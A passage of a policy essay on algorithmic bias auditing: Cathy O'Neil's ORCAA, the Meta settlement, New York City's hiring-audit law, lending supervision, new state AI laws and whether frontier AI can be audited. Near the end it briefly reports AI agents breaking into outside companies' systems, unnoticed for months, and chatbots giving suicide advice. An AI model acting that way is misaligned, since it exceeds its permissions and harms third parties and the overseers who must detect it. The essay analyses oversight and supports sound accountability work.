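ORCAA therefore proposed a balancing test. The auditor divides the share of variation in loss ratios that the credit score accounts for by the share of variation in credit scores that race accounts for. If the shares are 2 percent and 8 percent (again invented figures), the result is 0.25. A factor qualifies if this result is high enough and the second share is low enough. A third limit restricts how well all the accepted factors together may predict race. The slides label the three limits x, y and z but don't give their values.

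The test is flawed because it would count overcharging in the credit score's favour. A credit score predicts the loss ratio only if the insurer keeps a different share of the premium from people with low scores than from others. People with low scores may cost more to serve, but the insurer may also be overcharging them because they are less likely to shop around.

In a comment on the slides, Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, suggested a stricter condition for another factor, the value of the car. He expected insurers to argue that fixed costs, such as an agent's minimum commission, take up a larger share of the premium on a cheap car. He thought regulators would have to accept this argument even if car value was closely related to race. His condition would require "a clear causal relationship between this variable and the expense ratio". Applying it to credit scores would largely remove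 the flaw.

### The Meta settlement

O'Neil's case study for the California committee was a lawsuit about housing ads on Facebook. Federal prosecutors in New York sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in June 2022. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, published in the Harvard Law Review, Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed Black users ads for homes in majority-Black postcodes, and white users ads for homes in majority-white ones. Meta settled and agreed to change how it delivered the ads.

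The metric compares the people eligible to see an ad with those who saw it. It uses the earth mover's distance, which here is the smallest share of one audience that would have to change groups to match the other. If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience and 58 percent of the actual one, the distance is 8 percent.

The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the distance to 10 percent or less in 91.7 percent of the covered housing ads for sex, and in 81 percent for estimated race or ethnicity. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, would check the figures as an independent reviewer. In her slides, O'Neil emphasises that the targets tightened over time. Even the stricter targets allowed almost one ad in five to exceed the limit for race or ethnicity. The metric also takes the eligible audience as given, so it would not detect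 an advertiser who had excluded people when choosing that audience.

### HireVue and the paying client

The settlement set Meta's targets and provided for an outside check. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can choose what to have tested and how to describe the result. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing video interviews, publicised an ORCAA audit of its work, quoting a line that said its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

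Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it did not support such a broad conclusion. ORCAA had examined one use, assessments of early-career candidates, and not the facial analysis that had drawn much of the criticism of HireVue. HireVue announced at the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. Readers of the announcement could easily have thought ORCAA had cleared the company's products in general.

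The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, would call this a "second-party" audit, its term for a review by paid outsiders. It reserves "third-party" for audits by journalists, researchers and others who have no contract with the company, although many laws and auditors call paid outside reviews third-party too.

O'Neil proposes that auditors publish their methods and code, even where a client's results stay private. In HireVue's case, a public description of the method would have shown customers which uses ORCAA had left out. ORCAA does not fully meet this standard itself, since it calls Pilot, its platform for measuring bias, "proprietary". Open code would also not reveal whether a client had selected favourable data to supply.

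O'Neil also warns that a company can game a single number. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026), she argued that auditing cannot be reduced to a checklist and can create a false sense of security. By then, New York City had tried a law based largely on one statistic.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day.

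The required statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires this measurement, a "dial" in O'Neil's terms, but sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool that performs badly.

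The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool meets this test only if its output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or able to override other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an employer that lets a manager read the score alongside a CV can decide that the law does not apply.

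For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of enforcing the law when a missing report may mean that an employer broke it, decided that its tool was exempt, or used no such tool.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. One auditor said that the city's guidance hardly covered sampling, so someone acting in bad faith could easily pick data that would give "stellar results". Some software vendors resisted handing over data, although the law made employers responsible for the audit. One client had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because about half the national population was male.

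In the largest study of the audits themselves, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. Three-quarters of the reports used records from real hiring, but those records could come from several employers, so readers often could not tell how the tool worked at the company that posted the report. Some of the others used artificial data, including applicant scores from a random number generator.

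In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 percent of the individual ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count the audit in the 53 percent.

Missing data made even the good results uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

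selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 known women and 50 of 100 known men, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. The published impact ratio is 1. If all the unknown applicants were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, and their impact ratio from 0.5 to 1.5. On this assumption, 70 percent of the actual published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledged that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

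O'Neil's method would fill such gaps by inferring race and gender. ORCAA's website offers this as part of its service for Local Law 144, but Groves and colleagues report that the city's rules prohibit inferred data. The prohibition keeps bad guesses, such as the even split between men and women, out of the audits, but it also leaves many audits with too little data to support a conclusion.

Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not show how many applicants were in each group or whether any data were missing.

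By mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The city had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to report a violation, operators sent three to the right place.

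The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, citing extra money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had come from the FTC.

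### Audit-washing and stronger limits

Critics had warned of this kind of outcome before the law took effect. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that falsely assure the public that a company follows laws or ethical norms. One of its examples is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. In 2020 the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", and Facebook replied that it would not make every change they wanted. The company could ignore the auditors' honest findings, as with O'Neil's work at RiskMetrics.

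The AI Now Institute argues that audits can take the place of stronger rules. Companies can absorb testing and paperwork as a cost of business, and legislators who have required an audit may feel less need to ban a harmful practice or limit a company's power. The institute cites O'Neil's refusal in 2021 to audit Facebook as a whole. It contrasts broad audits with investigations in which a regulator checks for a specific breach, such as the Australian competition authority's investigation of the travel site Trivago.

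AI Now shows that business groups prefer voluntary frameworks to binding rules, but it does not show that audits have replaced bans that legislators would otherwise have passed. The record in New York supports AI Now's more modest point that a duty to test is a poor substitute for a limit. A law can contain both. O'Neil's 2020 plan would have barred the use of any algorithm that failed its audit, and the Meta settlement combined testing with targets.

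Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that if auditors begin only after an institution has chosen what its system should predict, they may certify an unjust policy because the software carries it out consistently. They want auditors to ask who set the goal, who benefits and how people can challenge a decision. O'Neil's own audits cover part of this, as she has questioned definitions of success since her TED talk. But an auditor under Local Law 144 can report the impact ratios without asking whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job.

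The city set no limit and relied on publicity to embarrass employers into improving. O'Neil considered when such pressure is fair in *The Shame Machine* (2022), her book about companies that profit from humiliation. She described the book's test to SuperDataScience as "voice and choice". By that test, shaming people is wrong if they could not have acted differently or cannot defend themselves. She considers powerful people proper targets because they can do both. She also credits international shaming with helping to end apartheid in South Africa, where the law itself was unjust. Employers in New York also had a choice and a voice, but a company that published a poor impact ratio risked more embarrassment than one that published nothing.

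## 2025 and 2026: State laws, lawsuits and the limits of auditing frontier AI

In her July 2026 interview with SuperDataScience, O'Neil said ORCAA had lost business since Donald Trump's re-election. Federal agencies were "no longer working on that stuff with us". Private clients had also disappeared, because most had come to the firm out of fear of regulators or lawsuits.

She named no agency or client, but federal policy did change in a way that would have this effect. In April 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination complaints, told its staff to close those based on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit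 Opportunity Act. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fair Lending Model* that this does not settle what the Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently found that it covers disparate impact. Borrowers and workers could still sue, but a company deciding whether to pay for a bias audit had much less reason to expect a federal investigation.

### What supervision made lenders do

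Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test their models for discrimination. Financial regulators routinely send examiners to lenders, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing. The EEOC instead relies almost entirely on complaints, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows enough to file one.

Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by these laws described a unit responsible for fair lending. Typically, the lender first ranks its models by risk. Reviewers then check each variable, and some reviewers sort the variables into green, yellow and red lists. Models may not use variables on the red list. The lender also tests the riskiest models for disparate impact. Lenders usually estimate borrowers' race from surname and address, a method that became standard after the CFPB published a paper on it.

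If the test finds a large gap, many lenders look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", one that performs about as well with a smaller gap. A few build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. Most remove one variable at a time and retrain the model, a method that several interviewees thought no longer worked for complex systems.

This is the closest American practice has come to the programme O'Neil has proposed since 2016, and the people who run it agreed with her about why it exists. One vendor said "no one does this stuff out of the good and kindness of their heart". Another saw no regular bias testing in insurance and expected none until the law required it.

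The programmes had limits. Executives could reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk. Some modellers argued that losing 0.000001 of AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people who default above those who repay, was too much. One vendor asked why lenders would not accept a 2.5 or 5 percent loss in performance to reduce a disparity, when they let a model slip that far before retraining it. One lender passed any model whose predictions were in line with each group's past default rates, which would leave an old disparity in place. Several interviewees wanted the CFPB to set a numerical standard, much as O'Neil had asked lawmakers in 2020 to define compliance. Interviews cannot measure how much fairer the loans became, but they show that supervision produced regular testing, which New York's hiring law mostly did not.

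### Illinois, Connecticut and Massachusetts

O'Neil hoped that the states would replace the lost federal pressure. She told SuperDataScience that Illinois had just passed an auditing law and that Connecticut had also recently passed a law. She said many of these measures would take effect in 2027 and require audits. Neither law requires the kind of audit she has promoted for ten years. Illinois requires audits of AI developers' safety procedures, and Connecticut's rules on hiring software don't require audits.

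| Measure | Who must act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Yearly independent audit of compliance with the act's safety and disclosure rules | Act in force January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Connecticut: Public Act 26-15, employment sections | Employers that use software as a substantial factor in decisions about staff or applicants | Written notice before the decision | October 1, 2027 |
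| Massachusetts: House proposal | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit of compliance | January 1, 2027 |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the start dates.

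The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements for the framework and for public reports on new models. Because developers write their own frameworks, a developer could pass the audit by promising little and doing what it promised.

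The bill bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. The auditor must describe its methodology in a report that the developer publishes with redactions, which partly meets O'Neil's demand for open methods. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

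In the same interview, O'Neil described a call that week with people in Massachusetts who were considering an audit law. She urged them to word it strongly, because some of her competitors would "literally write whatever you want to hear for a fee". She did not name a bill, but the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, from July 2026, fits her description. Like the Illinois act, it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". O'Neil thinks no such standards exist and somebody has to invent them. If she is right, the clause allows what she warned about, because auditors can choose an easy test.

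Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), objected to a similar clause in a House bill, writing that it raised "significant practical and implementation concerns". The bill would start the audits a year earlier than Illinois, leaving little time to develop standards.

Connecticut's law is closer to O'Neil's older concerns. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) will require employers to tell people which product they are using, what it is for, what personal data it analyses and where the data came from. The rule applies when the software "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision, a much lower threshold than New York City's. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that these provisions do not require risk assessments.

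A separate section, in force since October 1, 2026, may do more to encourage audits. It amends the state's employment discrimination law so that an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the software. A court may also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. This gives companies worried about "plausible deniability" a reason to test, because an employer that finds and fixes a problem can now cite that in its defense. But an employer that finds a problem and does nothing has produced evidence against itself, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against testing.

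Federal law could override all these measures, which is known as pre-emption. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Connecticut acted despite an executive order from Trump intended to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override state AI laws, and courts could strike them down in the lawsuits that Trump ordered the Justice Department to bring. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Pritzker wanted Congress to pass legislation similar to the Illinois act. The act allows for this by letting developers comply with federal rules instead, provided that those rules include equivalent audits.

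### OCEAN and statistical harm

In 2025 a representative of TikTok asked O'Neil, for the third time, to help the company defend itself against claims that it had harmed young women. She refused, and realised that she wanted to work for the other side, which could rarely afford her. She therefore started OCEAN, the ORCAA Collaborative Expert Assistance Network, a nonprofit that analyses data for lawyers who represent people harmed by technology. It has worked with the lawyer for parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots. O'Neil also gave a deposition in a case against an education company that, she said, had taken students' data and scored the students without their parents' permission. She has found that lawyers are happy to accept free help, but that it is hard to persuade foundations to pay for it.

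Companies often respond to such lawsuits by arguing that the person would have been harmed anyway. O'Neil answers with evidence about everyone in the same situation, because the data can usually show that an algorithm harmed a group but not which members it harmed.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply to an employer, and its software advances 200 men and 120 women. If the software treated both groups equally, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in a million times. At the men's rate, 200 women would have advanced, 80 more than did. But the software rejected 880 women, and 800 would have been rejected even at that rate. Each rejected woman has only about a 9 percent chance of being one of the 80, far below the "more likely than not" standard of a civil court.

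A class action avoids this problem by compensating the group. If each lost opportunity was worth $5,500, the employer would owe $440,000 (80 × $5,500), or $500 for each rejected woman. The total depends on what would have happened under a fair system. If the employer had only 320 places to fill, equal treatment would have given 160 to each group, and the women would be 40 places short instead of 80. The employer could also propose a legitimate factor that explains part of the gap, as in ORCAA's own audits.

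In April 2026 O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, advertised "Social Media is the New Tobacco", an episode of her podcast. The comparison suits her method. For decades, individual smokers lost almost all their lawsuits against cigarette companies. The industry agreed to its largest settlement in 1998, after states had sued over the cost of medical care for smokers as a group.

O'Neil thinks courts can act where Congress has not. Her example is a 2026 verdict against social media companies in a case about a girl's anxiety and depression. O'Neil told SuperDataScience that the girl won because "lobbyists didn't infiltrate the jury", which included parents who had seen the same thing happen to children they knew. She said the companies "had to pay up", but defendants can usually postpone payment while they appeal, and a higher court may reduce or overturn an award.

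Lobbyists can influence the laws that jurors apply, even though jurors themselves are harder to lobby than legislators. Neither the Illinois act nor Connecticut's notice rules let private citizens sue over a violation, so no jury of parents will hear such a case. The lenders' experience also counts against relying on lawsuits. People at banks told Black and colleagues that they worried more about the next examination than about private litigation. An examiner can find a problem before anyone complains, while a jury hears about it years after the harm. O'Neil seems to accept this, since she calls juries of angry parents "our last resort".

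### "Frontier AI Cannot Be Audited"

Lawsuits and audits both need a fairly specific harm to measure. O'Neil argued in "Frontier AI Cannot Be Audited", an essay published on mathbabe around mid-October 2026, that with the most capable general-purpose models there is no harm specific enough to measure.

Her first reason is that an audit has to focus on a particular use. An auditor of hiring software knows who might suffer from its mistakes and can design a cockpit to watch for those mistakes. But people use frontier models for many things, including cheating on homework, deceiving banks and hacking websites. O'Neil thinks these uses involve too many stakeholders and kinds of harm to cover in one cockpit.

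O'Neil had made the same argument about social media in an October 2021 Bloomberg column, *Facebook's Algorithms Are Too Big to Fix*. She wrote that her audits usually covered 10 or 12 groups of stakeholders, but that the list for Facebook's news feed was endless. She doubted that any auditor in 2016 could have foreseen how Facebook would become a tool for genocide in Myanmar.

Instead, she proposed that the FTC list the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as self-harm among teenage girls, and order Facebook to supply the data needed to test whether its algorithms contributed to them. The agency would use several measures of each harm, updated daily or weekly, and could hold the company liable for the results. O'Neil admitted that this monitoring would be "far from perfect". It would miss any harm the FTC had not thought to list, but it would not require anyone to understand the whole system.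 She allows for the same approach to frontier models when she writes that people should still monitor particular uses, such as attacks on a credit union.

The second reason, which is new, is that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, work in teams and do things their makers did not expect. O'Neil contrasts them with the older software that gave car insurance customers a risk score. An auditor could test that software on thousands of cases and expect it to behave the same way the next day.

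This is a strong objection to certifying an agent in advance, but a weaker one to monitoring it in use. An employer using a cockpit can count how many men and women an agent advances without predicting how it will read each application. Monitoring is much harder for an agent with broad access to the internet, because nobody knows which results to measure.

O'Neil expects companies to claim that they have audited their models anyway. She compares them to the Dutch boy who put his finger in the dike. When a chatbot gives someone advice on suicide, the company adds a benchmark (a standard test) to check that it no longer does. Then a user asks the same question "for a friend", and the company needs another benchmark. Each repair is useful, but a model that passes every test may still have thousands of undiscovered faults.

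She adds that companies do not even have to report the new holes, which is nearly right. The Illinois act will require developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the definition mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model that broke into another company's systems, hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would usually not count.

### Auditing the company instead

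Nine months before O'Neil's essay, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders could and should audit frontier AI. They define an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would interview staff, see confidential material, including training processes and records of decisions, and examine models that a company uses internally but has not released.

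For example, a company might claim that only a few employees can copy its most powerful model. An auditor could inspect the access records and try to get around the controls. Whether the claim is true does not depend on how many uses the model has, so O'Neil's first objection does not apply.

O'Neil and Brundage and colleagues mean different things by "audit". O'Neil writes that if an algorithm passes a safety audit, "it should mean the product is safe". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a more limited conclusion and state how confident they are in it. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two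 levels are not yet feasible, so for now auditors have to take some things on trust, even in a good audit.

Brundage and colleagues share several of O'Neil's worries. They want an audit's conclusion to lapse when a change to the AI system undermines it, continuous monitoring between full reviews, a body to oversee the auditors, and alternatives to having the company pay for its own audit. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain work if these proposals were adopted. O'Neil, by contrast, was arguing against a market her own firm might have entered.

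O'Neil goes too far in writing that people who claim to have audited a frontier model are misleading the public, or trying to. An auditor can honestly report that a company follows its security policy. But the HireVue case showed how easily a company can present a narrow finding as general approval, and companies would be tempted to do the same with a yearly certificate under the Illinois act.

Her objection is stronger against the more ambitious FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Such a judgement comes close to certifying safety and requires some idea of what agents will do. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Their best argument is about detection. In 2026 AI developers disclosed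 that their models had broken into outside companies' systems, and one developer discovered its cases only when it reviewed its records months later. An auditor can check that developers keep and review such records even if the auditor can't predict what an agent will do.

In Europe, a regulator can do some of this work itself. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission does not depend on developers for business, so it avoids the conflict of interest that O'Neil has worried about since the case of the rating agencies, but it still has to decide which harms to test for.

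### Criminal charges and a separate financial system

By September 2026 O'Neil was proposing measures that did not depend on auditing. In "AI Kill Switches Won't Be Enough", posted on mathbabe on September 18, she argued that a switch for shutting down American companies' models would not stop criminals abroad from using AI agents to attack bank accounts. She wanted prosecutors to be able to charge individuals when AI causes large-scale economic or physical harm, and she wanted to keep AI agents out of the financial system.

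These proposals reflect her fears. In an essay two days earlier, she had rejected scenarios in which AI causes human extinction and predicted mass theft and hacking instead. The Illinois act might not cover much of that, because a gang that used AI to empty thousands of bank accounts in separate attacks might never cause $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

Criminal liability would change the incentives of executives who can treat a fine as a business expense. O'Neil does not say whom prosecutors should charge when a developer trains a model, another company turns it into an agent and a customer gives it a careless instruction. She also does not say whether prosecutors would have to prove intent or only negligence. She acknowledges that international gangs would remain hard to prosecute, which is why she also wants the separation.

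Her case for separation conflicts with part of the earlier essay. On September 16 she wrote that people would not hand over the financial system to AI because they did not trust it. Two days later she complained that Mastercard had joined Visa in letting AI agents shop for customers. A rule could stop card companies from doing this, but it would not stop a criminal's agent from logging in with a stolen password. To keep that agent out, banks would have to distinguish software from customers reliably. O'Neil instead expects banks to disconnect from the internet within about two years, so that customers have to withdraw cash in person.
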